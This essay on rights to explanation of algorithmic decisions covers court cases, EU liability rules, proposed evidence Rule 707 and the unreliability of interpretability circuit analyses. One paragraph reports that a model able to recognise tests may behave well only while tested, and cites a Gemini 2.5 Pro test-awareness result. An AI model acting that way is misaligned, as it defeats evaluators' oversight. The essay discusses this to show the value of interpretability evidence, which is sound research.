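Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, asks what people need to stand up for themselves in institutions they can't avoid. An explanation may cite the causes of a decision, the reasons that motivated the decision-maker, or the reasons that count in favour of the decision. Vredenburgh argues that people need causal explanations, such as what generally helps borrowers to repay, so they can plan ahead. They also need normative explanations, which state the relevant rule and the main reasons for having and applying it, so they can hold decision-makers to account.

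In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family. They may learn which factor counted against them and still not realise that there is anything to contest, because nobody has told them why the employer considers that factor relevant.

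Vredenburgh thinks a fairly general description of the rule is usually enough. The algorithm that the Australian government used to detect overpaid welfare benefits assumed that people earn their income evenly over the year. People with seasonal work therefore received false debt notices for periods when they had earned little or nothing. Anyone who knew the rule and the reason for it could see the mistake without a record of how a particular notice was produced.

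Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no moral right to most kinds of explanation. Their argument does not affect existing statutory rights, but anyone who wants to expand those rights on moral grounds would need to answer it.

Vredenburgh's argument is harder to apply to a neural network than to the Australian rule, which was short and written down. Vredenburgh suggests that experts could build a simpler model with explicit rules and check that it gives the same outputs as the network on new cases. A bank could then use the simple model to explain decisions made by the complex one. But even if there were excellent reasons for the simple rules, the bank's model may not have used those rules.

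### A good defence of the wrong procedure

The two lenders discussed earlier penalise the same street, one because of past defaults and the other because its network estimates ethnic origin from the address. The first lender writes that borrowers in the area have often defaulted, adds the figures and cites its lending policy. The second lender could send the same letter. Every statistic in it would be true and the argument would be valid, but the letter would justify a procedure the second lender didn't follow.

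Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools, but admits that these might be only "seemingly convincing". As a safeguard, Górski proposes a layer of logical rules containing expert knowledge of how the system works, which helps only if the experts have that knowledge. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call explainable AI "fool's gold" for lawmakers who want transparency. They recommend facing the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability openly and, where appropriate, using models that people can interpret directly, even if those are less accurate.

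American courts have long dealt with reasons given after a decision. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court reviewed an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. The order barred a utility company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The Commission had relied on principles that courts had developed for people in positions of trust. The Court found that those principles didn't support the order. It also refused to uphold the order on other grounds, because a court must judge an agency's action by the grounds the agency invoked when it acted.

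In *Chenery*, the Supreme Court looked at the grounds in the official record and didn't ask what had gone through the commissioners' minds, so the case gives less support than it seems to for people who want the real causes. The commission reconsidered the case and reached the same result for new reasons, and in 1947 the court upheld the new decision. A sceptic could call the second set of reasons a rationalisation of a decision the commission had already made. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the court had also said that lawyers should not have questioned a cabinet secretary about how he reached a decision.

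An agency's stated grounds therefore resemble a deployer's recorded policy much more than a model's internal causes. The closest equivalent of *Chenery* for a bank would be a rule that it must defend a refusal by the policy it cited at the time, and may not let its lawyers find a better one later. (*Chenery* itself binds federal agencies, not banks.)

The comparison fails in one respect. Officials who sign an order adopt its reasons as their own, and the order is the decision. When a bank uses a network, the bank's policy is separate from the network's calculation, and the two can differ without anybody at the bank knowing. Courts sometimes look beyond the record even for human officials. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the US government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed the reason was contrived. Deeks (2019) expects that if judges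 demand explainable AI as part of an agency's reasons, agency heads will insist on using it before anyone sues.

Existing rules on credit decisions require more than the recorded policy. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and Regulation B requires an American lender's reasons to relate to factors it actually scored. A lender that gave a good justification based on a different procedure would violate both rules.

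### Which causes matter

Supporters of the justification view can accept all this and reply that causes become relevant only once a norm forbids some of them. In van Fraassen's terms, the norm supplies the relevance relation. Thousands of internal steps contribute to a refusal, and no court wants to hear about all of them. The second lender's estimate of ethnic origin stands out because the GDPR restricts decisions based on such data. Without that rule, the estimate would be no more relevant than any other number in the network.

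This reply seems right about the order in which a court should proceed. It also makes the technical task easier, because an expert only has to find out whether the network estimates ethnic origin and uses the estimate, rather than explain the whole refusal. But the court still needs an answer, and it can't get one from legal argument. The law varies in how often it forbids a cause rather than an outcome, and this matters most in discrimination law.

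The reply also assumes that somebody already suspects the forbidden cause. The applicant on the penalised street can't invoke the rule about ethnic origin if the letter mentions only default rates. Sometimes people discover a cause before they have a norm for it. No law mentions web browsers, and an employer would probably not ask whether an applicant's browser is a fair reason for rejection until it learned that its model used that information.

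## The view that testing, liability and disclosure do the work

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that institutions should authorise AI systems much as they authorise surgeons. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without knowing what happens in the surgeon's brain. It relies on exams, supervised practice and a record of results. If an operation goes badly, the patient can sue and a medical board can withdraw the surgeon's licence.

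Konrad and colleagues base their argument on the difference between explaining a system and authorising its use. An explanation describes how the system reaches its outputs. Authorising it requires asking whether it has a clearly limited task, whether anyone will notice when it starts to fail, and who will be responsible for any harm. Anybody can explain the made-up bank's formula, but the bank still shouldn't use it if no one has checked whether people who score above 10 repay their loans. A network that nobody understands may be acceptable for a narrow job if people can check its outputs. Konrad and colleagues use "open-box fallacy" for the demand that knowledge of a model's internals should decide whether anyone may use it. They value such knowledge, but only as one kind of evidence alongside behavioural tests, independent review, and the views of experts and affected people.

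They want a separate authorisation for each use because AI systems do well at some tasks and badly at others. In a field experiment they cite, consultants who used AI did better on many tasks, but on one complex management problem they were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than consultants without it. This unevenness also weakens the comparison with surgeons. A hospital can assume that someone who passed the surgical exams can count the instruments after an operation, but researchers found in 2024 that language models could recognise letters and not count them reliably. An examiner therefore learns less from testing a model than from testing a person, so a model needs a narrower licence.

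### Six requirements, and the weakest one decides

Konrad and colleagues propose a standard called Verification Coverage. For each use of a system, a reviewer scores each of six components 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table shows their ratings of American credit law on the same components, using a rougher scale.

| Component | What the reviewer asks | Suggested evidence | US credit |
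|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within the authorised purpose? | Share of logged queries within the declared scope | High |
| Verifier strength | Can anyone check the outputs? | A check for each output, and figures on how accurate the checkers are | Medium |
| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone notice failures after release? | A statistically valid monitoring plan | Low |
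| Accountability clarity | Who is responsible? | A named party in the deployment record | High |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | An appeal route, with response times and results | High |
| Revocation readiness | When and how would someone withdraw the system? | Fixed thresholds and a named decision-maker | Medium |

The overall result is the lowest of the six marks:

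VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

If the made-up bank meets every requirement except monitoring, its average is 5/6, or about 0.83, but its minimum is 0. The bank therefore may not use the system until it starts monitoring. Even if the minimum is 1, the responsible institution may still decide against the use.

Konrad and colleagues give at least one "low" rating to each of the five areas they assess. In medicine, the weak component is monitoring. A 2024 review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration found that the documents for only 62 of them (9%) contained a prospective study for monitoring the device after its release. Konrad and colleagues say this gap would block authorisation under their standard. They reasonably treat the ratings as a list of things to fix, but the ratings also weaken the historical argument, because if societies knew how to govern expertise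 they can't see into, medicine at least should pass.

The fifth component also reintroduces explanation. New York City requires employers to get a bias audit before they use an automated hiring tool, publish a summary and notify candidates. Konrad and colleagues note that a rejected candidate may still have no meaningful way to challenge the tool's part in the decision. They want people to be able to obtain reasons, and they cite counterfactual explanations as evidence that this is possible with an opaque model. But they don't say what makes a reason adequate. If the applicant is entitled to an explanation of the procedure the bank "actually applied", a good monitoring plan won't provide it.

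Konrad and colleagues make their largest concession about deception. They accept that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect hidden aims, and that such evidence is necessary where nothing else is reliable. Tests of behaviour can fail here because a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests. In one experiment Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 0.83 at telling test conversations from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Konrad and colleagues add that finding a problem doesn't fix it, and cite a clinical study with a 53-point gap between what could be detected inside a model and what its answers reflected. That limitation matters less to a court, which can order a lender to stop using the model, than to an engineer who has to repair it.

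### Do machines face a double standard?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that some proposals for explainable AI hold machines to a higher standard than people. They review evidence that people often don't know why they made a decision. A loan officer who has turned someone down may give a sensible reason that had little to do with the decision, and regulators don't ask for evidence of what happened in the officer's brain. In everyday life people explain each other's actions by beliefs and aims, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithmic decisions should be explained in a similar way, rather than by describing the system's architecture.

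One reply is that different standards for people and machines are reasonable if machines are easier to examine. Researchers can rerun a network with one component switched off, which nobody can do with a loan officer's brain. Another reply is that a prejudiced loan officer affects only that officer's customers, whereas a bank may use the same network in every branch. These replies justify asking more of machines when the answer would be useful, but they don't show that an account of the internals is always useful.

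Konrad and colleagues cite a 2017 study as a warning. In it, the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of their field to a simulated microprocessor whose every connection they already knew. They disabled its transistors one at a time and found some that stopped the game Donkey Kong but no other game. It would be wrong to call these the Donkey Kong transistors, since a transistor performs a much more basic function. An expert who switches off part of a credit network, sees a refusal become an approval and calls that part "the address component" could be making the same mistake.

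EU lawmakers seem to have shared some of this caution. Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Explainable AI in the Context of the AI Act*, concluded that the Act neither requires explanation methods nor bans opaque models, and that it relies on documentation and human oversight. They were analysing the proposed Act. Article 86 of the final Act also gives affected people the right to an explanation, but it doesn't prescribe a technique, so their conclusion about methods still stands. It is harder to maintain that the Act requires only documentation and oversight.

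### When nobody can explain the fault

Liability law deals with opacity more directly, by deciding who loses the case if nobody can explain what happened. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that day to update their national laws to comply. The 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier products. However, a substantial modification can bring an older system under the new rules, even if the modification comes from the system's own continued learning.

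Suppose an insulin pump uses a neural network to set doses, and it injures a patient by giving far too high a dose. The patient normally has to prove that they were harmed, that the pump was defective, and that the defect caused the harm. Proving a defect in a neural network could be practically impossible for a patient whose only evidence is the pump and a hospital bill.

Article 9 therefore lets the patient ask for evidence. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must require the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court may order only necessary and proportionate disclosure, and it must consider trade secrets, which it can protect with confidentiality measures. It may also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, if the cost and effort would be proportionate.

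Article 10 then sets out when the court must presume what the patient can't prove.

| What has happened or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | A defect |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | A defect |
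| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical or scientific reasons, and the claimant shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

The drafters wrote the last one with AI in mind. Recital 48 mentions a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system, and adds that she doesn't have to explain which characteristics of the system make this difficult. The patient can therefore win even if no one finds out what the network did. But the manufacturer may want to show that the network worked properly and something else caused the overdose, so the directive gives it a financial reason to understand its own product.

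This is probably the best example of a legal system managing without an explanation, but it doesn't help the refused loan applicant. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. According to its recitals, purely economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination do not in themselves create liability. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, with disclosure duties and a presumption for fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

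Equality law has a similar device. In *Danfoss* (1989), employees of a Danish company couldn't tell how it had calculated their individual pay supplements. The CJEU held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women in a fairly large group of employees earn less than men on average, the employer has to prove that it doesn't discriminate. Nobody had to reconstruct the managers' thinking, but the claimant did need the average pay of the men and women. Someone suing a lender would need comparable figures, which perhaps only the lender has.

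### Asking for evidence one can't yet describe

The main objection to this approach is that the people who need to test a system often can't get access to it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) studies American disputes over AI and earlier kinds of automation. It describes a trap in which a claimant must justify a request for evidence but can't do so without that evidence. The paper calls this the "privatization of proof" because a private company controls the evidence and can insist on the justification.

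Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated him high on all three of its scales. The judge cited those scores, among other factors, when ruling out probation and sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis wanted to know how the program weighed its factors and which population it had compared him with. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that he had received due process without this information. He could see his scores, check the 21 entries about his criminal history and read the developer's public guide.

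The Wisconsin judges relied on a validation study from New York, though they acknowledged that nobody had completed one for Wisconsin. They required future reports to carry a warning about the missing study and about the developer withholding the weights as a trade secret. The warning is meant to make judges careful with the score, but it gives defendants no way to check it. Outside researchers later found that the program predicted reoffending in a Florida county no better than a model with two features. They did this without the secret code, which supports the case for behavioural testing, but their results came two years after the court ruled against Loomis.

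The developer's own tests played a larger part in the disputes over TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixtures of several people's DNA. It calculates how much more probable the evidence is if a suspect contributed to the mixture than if the suspect didn't. In *Chubbs* (2015), a California appeal court overturned an order to disclose the source code. The court doubted that the defence needed the code, because its expert understood the method from patents and articles. It also considered the existing testimony and published studies sufficient.

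A New Jersey appeal court looked at much the same material in *State v. Pickett* (2021) and ordered disclosure. It noted that the developer, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed publications, and that either his company, Cybergenetics, or law enforcement had carried out 35 of the 36 validation studies. The version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the state cited. Cybergenetics had offered to let the defence read the code at the prosecutor's office under video surveillance, taking only handwritten notes and accepting an automatic liability of $1 million. The court found that these terms made a meaningful review impossible.

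Pickett's success was unusual. Cen and colleagues counted 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over TrueAllele's source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. All 24 concern one program and the decisions weren't independent, so the count doesn't give a refusal rate for AI cases in general. The New Jersey court called the earlier rulings a "house of cards" because each had relied uncritically on the same developer's evidence.

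In Europe, the CJEU and Germany's Federal Court of Justice have refused to accept trade secrecy as an automatic reason to withhold information. American judges can also reject that argument. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, people with developmental disabilities sued the state of Idaho after a program cut their care budgets. They obtained the training data, every weight, and the inputs and outputs for each participant. The state had never tested the program for accuracy or bias, and in 2016 the court found the program unconstitutional and ordered the state to redesign it. The program was a fairly simple weighted formula, much like the made-up bank's, so disclosing the weights came close to explaining it.

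### Reading code and tracing a network

Pickett's argument relied partly on the example of another DNA program, FST. A federal judge in New York had ordered the disclosure of its source code in 2016, and an audit found that the program left out locations in the DNA, called loci, when they provided little information. This wasn't apparent from the documentation, and researchers later showed that the omission could make the evidence against a defendant seem stronger than it was.

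In a simplified, made-up example, a program calculates a ratio for each locus and multiplies the ratios together. A ratio above 1 points towards the suspect and a ratio below 1 points away. If three loci give 20, 5 and 0.5, the result is 20 × 5 × 0.5 = 50. If the program drops the third because 0.5 is weak evidence, the result is 100 and the evidence looks twice as strong, although the description "calculate a ratio for each locus and multiply" is still roughly correct.

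A tester with access to the program might have noticed that changing the data at such a locus made no difference, but only if she had a reason to try that change. An auditor with the code can find the instruction by reading, and a second auditor can confirm it at the same line.

An auditor learns much less from the source code of a neural network, whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned in training. The two lenders that penalise the same street could be running identical code. An expert looking for something like FST's omission in a network would have to experiment on the trained model, using ablation or activation patching, and interpret the results. An applicant might therefore learn very little from a court order that covers only source code. The code could still reveal choices that people made, such as an instruction to leave borrowers from certain areas out of the training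 data.

*Pickett* is better support for independent scrutiny, which may or may not involve a model's internals, than for examining those internals in particular.

Even the code of an ordinary program may not be enough to check its decisions. The Houston school district used a secret program called EVAAS to rate teachers by the growth in their students' test scores. During a lawsuit, the teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still couldn't reproduce the ratings because each one depended on data about all the other teachers. In 2017 the judge declined to order disclosure of the developer's secrets. He reasoned that if a public body makes important employment decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secrets alone. The case settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers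 because of ratings they couldn't verify.

That solution fits the view of Konrad and colleagues well, because an institution that can't offer a real appeal loses permission to use the system. It doesn't require disclosure from the developer or an explanation from a scientist. The Wisconsin court could have chosen this solution for COMPAS but did not adopt it.

### Trading one kind of access for another

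Cen and colleagues think claimants can sometimes do without access to a model's internals. They list seven things that companies usually have and claimants lack: the model, its data, its documentation, logs of its use, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. One can sometimes replace another. A claimant who can query the model many times, has the computing power to analyse its answers, and can see the logs may learn as much as someone with access to the internals.

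In their example, a publisher catches a chatbot reproducing its articles, and the developer replies that the chatbot merely predicted what journalists typically write. The publisher could test whether the model contains the articles without examining its internals, by querying several models of similar size. If only the models released after an article appeared can reproduce it, ordinary prediction is an unlikely explanation. If the developer can no longer run the old models, it might offer a search of the training data instead.

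An audit of Michigan's unemployment agency shows even better what outside checks can do. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency's MiDAS system accused people of fraud with no human involved in the decisions. The state's auditor general later reviewed more than 22,000 of these accusations and found that 93% did not involve fraud. The auditor had access to thousands of files, which no individual claimant had, but didn't need to trace the system's steps to show that its accusations were usually wrong.

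To settle disputes over access, Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test:

1. The court compares what each side has. It stops if the claimant can already prove the claim, or couldn't prove it even with everything the company has.
2. The court works out the least access that would reproduce the elements of the legal claim, and uses this as a baseline. It allows the claimant's request only if the benefit divided by the risk to the company is at least as high as for the baseline.
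3. The company may propose an alternative, such as supervised testing, if this is equally useful for proving the claim and doesn't lower the ratio of benefit to risk.

Suppose some applicants claim that the made-up bank's new network disadvantages an ethnic group. Query access and a sample of applications would be enough to reproduce the pattern, and the court values the benefit of this access at 60 and the risk at 20, a ratio of 3. The applicants ask for a copy of the whole network, which has a benefit of 100 and a risk of 50. The ratio is 2, so the court refuses. If they ask instead for a court-appointed expert to examine the network on the bank's premises, and this halves the risk to 25, the ratio rises to 4 and the court grants the request.

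The numbers are hard to find. Cen and colleagues measure the benefit by what equivalent access would cost the claimant to obtain independently, and the risk by what the company might lose and how likely that loss is. For a large network, the cost of training could dominate both figures, so the ratio of benefit to risk would depend mainly on the chance of a leak. What the evidence would prove matters in the first step, but only as a yes-or-no question. A judge would probably have to use the formula to identify the right considerations rather than to calculate a result.

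The baseline is more promising, because it makes access depend on the legal claim. In the example of the two lenders that penalise the same street, queries are enough for an applicant who argues that the penalty falls mostly on one ethnic group, but not for one who argues that the lender's network estimates ethnic origin. Documents would help the second applicant only if somebody at the lender had planned or noticed the estimate. Otherwise, proving the claim would require access to the network itself. Cen and colleagues recognise the general problem, which they call model multiplicity. Several explanations may fit the same outputs, but only some would make the company liable.

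Logs may also be hard to get. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* points out that the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules also delays the duties to record events automatically and keep the logs, including the requirement that deployers keep them for at least six months. And a log that holds only the final score can't show how the network arrived at it.

### Where proposed Rule 707 stands

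American federal courts also have to decide when a party may use an AI system's output as evidence. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's opinion must rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party might avoid these requirements by presenting the output through a technician who ran the system but knows nothing about how it works. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to prevent this and published a first version for comment in August 2025.

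Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the members revised the draft in May 2026 but decided not to take it further for the time being. The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could rely on other proof.

Under the draft note for judges, if nobody can explain how a system reached a result, the court should "in most cases" find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable. The party may overcome this by having an expert show how developers trained the system and by proving, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors. Konrad and colleagues would start from the testing rather than the explanation, but they could accept that result. The note also asks judges to consider whether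 the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to the system, a factor that would have been useful to the defence in *Chubbs*.

The draft may never become a rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission by Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents companies and defence lawyers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

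Rule 707 would not entitle a refused applicant to an explanation. It deals with AI output that a party uses to prove something, whereas an applicant who sues a bank is disputing the output. Rule 702 already applies to experts who testify for either side in such a case, and it applies to interpretability research as much as to DNA analysis. An expert who testifies about a circuit in a model would have to show that the method for finding it is reliable.

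## Whether two analysts would report the same circuit

Suppose the applicant sues the bank, and each side hires an expert to examine the bank's network. Both experts are competent and use the same software with settings they can defend. One reports that the refusal arose in a few components near the input, and the other that it arose in hundreds of components near the output. The judge has good reason to doubt the method, whichever expert she finds more convincing.

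Software for producing this kind of evidence already exists. Glassbox AI's *Glassbox 4.3.0* is an open-source program that finds a circuit for a prompt, such as a short loan application, and drafts the documentation that Annex IV of the AI Act requires. Its developers advertise the result as a "court-ready evidence package" but say it doesn't guarantee compliance.

### Thousands of ways to analyse one model

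*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often two competent analysts would disagree. The experiment had GPT-2 small complete the sentence about Mary and John, a task also used in many earlier studies of circuits.

An analyst who searches for a circuit has to make several choices, such as what value to substitute for one she removes and how well the circuit has to perform. Mahale identified seven such choices, took every option from published software or research, and registered the plan before running the combinations. Mahale planned 18,480 analyses, but a software error crashed every run that used one of the seven search objectives, leaving 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required standard, and 8,279 did not.

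A fixed program then turned every circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file under Annex IV. The main version, for the human overseer, gives which layers contain most of the circuit (early, middle or late) and the circuit's size (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there are nine possible statements.

The flip rate F is the probability that two analyses picked at random give different statements:

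F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the total number of analyses, n is the number that give a particular statement, and Σ means adding up over all the statements. Suppose six of ten analyses give one statement, three give a second, and one gives a third. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to pick one analysis and then another. Both give the first statement in 6 × 5 = 30 of these, and both give the second in 3 × 2 = 6. The third statement adds no matches because only one analysis gives it. The two analyses therefore match in 36 of the 90 cases, so F = 1 − 36/90 = 0.6.

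In Mahale's experiment, 73.2% of pairs disagreed. The most common explanation of the behaviour, given in 41.1% of the analyses, was a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, given in 28.5%, was a sparse circuit in the late layers.

Mahale then calculated how much disagreement would remain if all analysts made one of the choices in the same way.

| Choice that everyone makes alike | Pairs that still disagree |
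|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| How to measure the circuit's performance | 59.4% |
| What replaces a removed value | 70.1% |
| What the search tries to preserve | 70.2% |
| How well the circuit must perform | 70.7% |
| Which altered sentences supply the replacement values | 70.9% |
| Which version of the prompts to use | 72.3% |
| Which random sample of prompts to use | 73.1% |

A regulator who standardised only one of these choices would therefore achieve little. If she standardised all seven, two analysts would report the same circuit almost by definition, but that circuit could still be wrong.

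### How much of the disagreement is about size

The circuits in the experiment ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the network's 32,491 connections. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. Those pairs still disagreed about whether the behaviour arose in the early, middle or late layers.

Even this lower figure may make agreement look better than it is. It includes 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, and all circuits of the same size in this group led to the same statement. Random sets of that many connections also agree, because they touch every component in the network, so the agreement means very little. Mahale's figures imply that without these large circuits, about 45% of pairs of equal-sized circuits disagree.

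With size held fixed, 27.5% of pairs of circuits found by the search gave different versions of the full statement, compared with 42.3% for random sets of connections. The difference comes from circuits with up to 200 connections. Mahale also measured overlap, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The median overlap was about 4%, which is what two circuits of 100 connections have if they share 8. The average was 14%, about 45 times what chance would produce.

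The experiment tested one small model from 2019 on one task, and Mahale doesn't claim to know whether larger models would do better or worse. Discarding analyses also skewed the results towards one measure of performance. That measure lost only 13 of its 3,960 analyses while another lost 3,083, so the first accounts for 52% of the remaining results instead of a quarter. The flip rate also depends on the program that writes the statements. Different cut-offs for sparse and distributed circuits moved the rate between 70% and 77%, and leaving circuit size out of the statements, while still letting it vary, lowered the rate to 57.3%.

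Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, and promised to report the result whatever the outcome. No result had appeared by early December 2026.

### A rule for filing

Mahale also proposes a rule for deciding when a provider may rely on a statement about a circuit. The provider lists every choice that a competent analyst could defend, publishes the program that turns circuits into statements, and runs the combinations. The statement is fit to file at tolerance α if

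π* ≥ 1 − α

where π* is the share of analyses that give the commonest statement. In the example with ten analyses, π* is 6/10. (It equals F here only by coincidence.) At a tolerance of 20%, the commonest statement needs a share of at least 80%, so the provider couldn't file it. With a share of 41.1%, Mahale's commonest statement fails at tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%.

The rule's main attraction is that a regulator could apply it without deciding which of the experts' choices is correct. But its loosest version is quite lenient. If ten analyses split 8, 1 and 1 among three statements, the most common statement passes, even though 38% of the pairs of analyses disagree.

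The provider also has too much control over the result. It could leave awkward options off the list, or write a statement so vague that every analysis supports it, such as "the output depends on the input". It would be better if a standards body drew up the list and decided what the statement must include. Computing time could be another obstacle. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of graphics-processor time to find 75 circuits with a slower search method, and their largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

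### Different tests, different questions

Analysts disagree partly because they are answering different questions. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the 26-head Mary-and-John circuit, which had originally scored 87%. They made small changes to the test, such as removing individual connections instead of whole heads, or using values from another sentence instead of an average. Some versions gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning it preferred "John".

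The order of the arithmetic also affects the score. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points in one sentence and 1 point in another, while the circuit's margins are 3 points and 2 points. If the analyst adds up the margins first, both totals are 5 points and the circuit scores 100%. If she first works out a percentage for each sentence, she gets 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. A refused applicant needs the score for their own case, and Miller and colleagues found that the circuit they tested was faithful on average but not for many single sentences.

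Some of these choices have a right answer. If a researcher describes a circuit as a set of connections, the test should remove connections. Other choices depend on what the analyst wants to explain. Replacing values with zero destroys the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the part of the network that computes this. Replacing them with averages from similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to include the part that picks the right name. In van Fraassen's terms, the two tests use different contrast classes, so two experts who chose different tests could both be right.

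Miller and colleagues also tested tiny networks that programmers had built from known instructions, so the correct circuit was also known. Three automated search methods found exactly that circuit, provided the search and the definition of the correct circuit used the same kind of replacement. But differences in replacement can't account for most of the disagreement Mahale found, since 70.1% of pairs still disagreed when everyone replaced removed values in the same way.

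### Circuits as estimates

Another source of disagreement is chance. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. They studied three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with a billion parameters. For each combination of task and model, they created 100 datasets by drawing examples at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and used each one to search for a circuit.

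The average overlap between these circuits was 0.561, roughly what two circuits of 100 connections each would have if they shared 72. The circuits were more stable when the researchers generated fresh examples (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799). Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap under random redrawing is above 0.8.

Much of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across sentences was often close to half its average. The fast approximations that most search programs use often raised the standard deviation above the average. Exact measurement requires two runs of the model for each connection on each sentence, or about 6.5 million runs for GPT-2 small and 100 sentences.

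Changing the settings could alter the circuit even more than changing the data. In one Llama model, some settings produced circuits whose overlap with the typical circuit was below 0.1.

Researchers are trying to make circuit discovery more consistent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* identifies why a leading search method gives varying results and reduces the variation. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) runs the same analysis with several settings for discarding weak connections and keeps only the connections that survive every time. The resulting circuit is 28 times smaller than all the versions combined, but it keeps 86% of the causal influence in the full graph. An expert could defend such a circuit more easily than one that depends on a single setting, but she could still face questions about everything she did before discarding connections.

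### Different circuits that do the same job

More data wouldn't remove all the disagreement, because a network may contain several circuits that explain its behaviour equally well. Méloux and other researchers showed this earlier by listing every possible explanation for very small networks that compute simple logical functions. According to Makou and colleagues, Méloux's team found multiple circuits that made no errors, and more than one valid interpretation of the same circuit.

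Suppose the made-up bank's network calculates the penalty for debt twice, once in an early layer and once in a late one, and subtracts the larger result. Both come to 8 for our applicant. An analyst who first removes the early component sees no change in the score of 7, because the late one still supplies the penalty. She discards the early component and then finds that she can't remove the late one without changing the score. A colleague who tests the late component first discards it and keeps the early one. The first analyst reports that the refusal arose in the late layers, and her colleague reports that it arose in the early layers, although both would agree that the bank refused the loan because of the applicant's debt.

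Makou and colleagues found something similar in real networks. They grouped the words in their copying task by frequency in the training data. In each of five models, they searched for a circuit three times with each of four word groups and three times with a mixed group. The resulting 75 circuits varied considerably. In the largest model, even circuits found with the same group of words had an average overlap of only 0.385.

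Makou and colleagues then tested whether these differences mattered. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one group of words improved performance on the other groups 81–97% as much as on that group. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small models to follow two different rules, and they could tell the rules apart using the tests.

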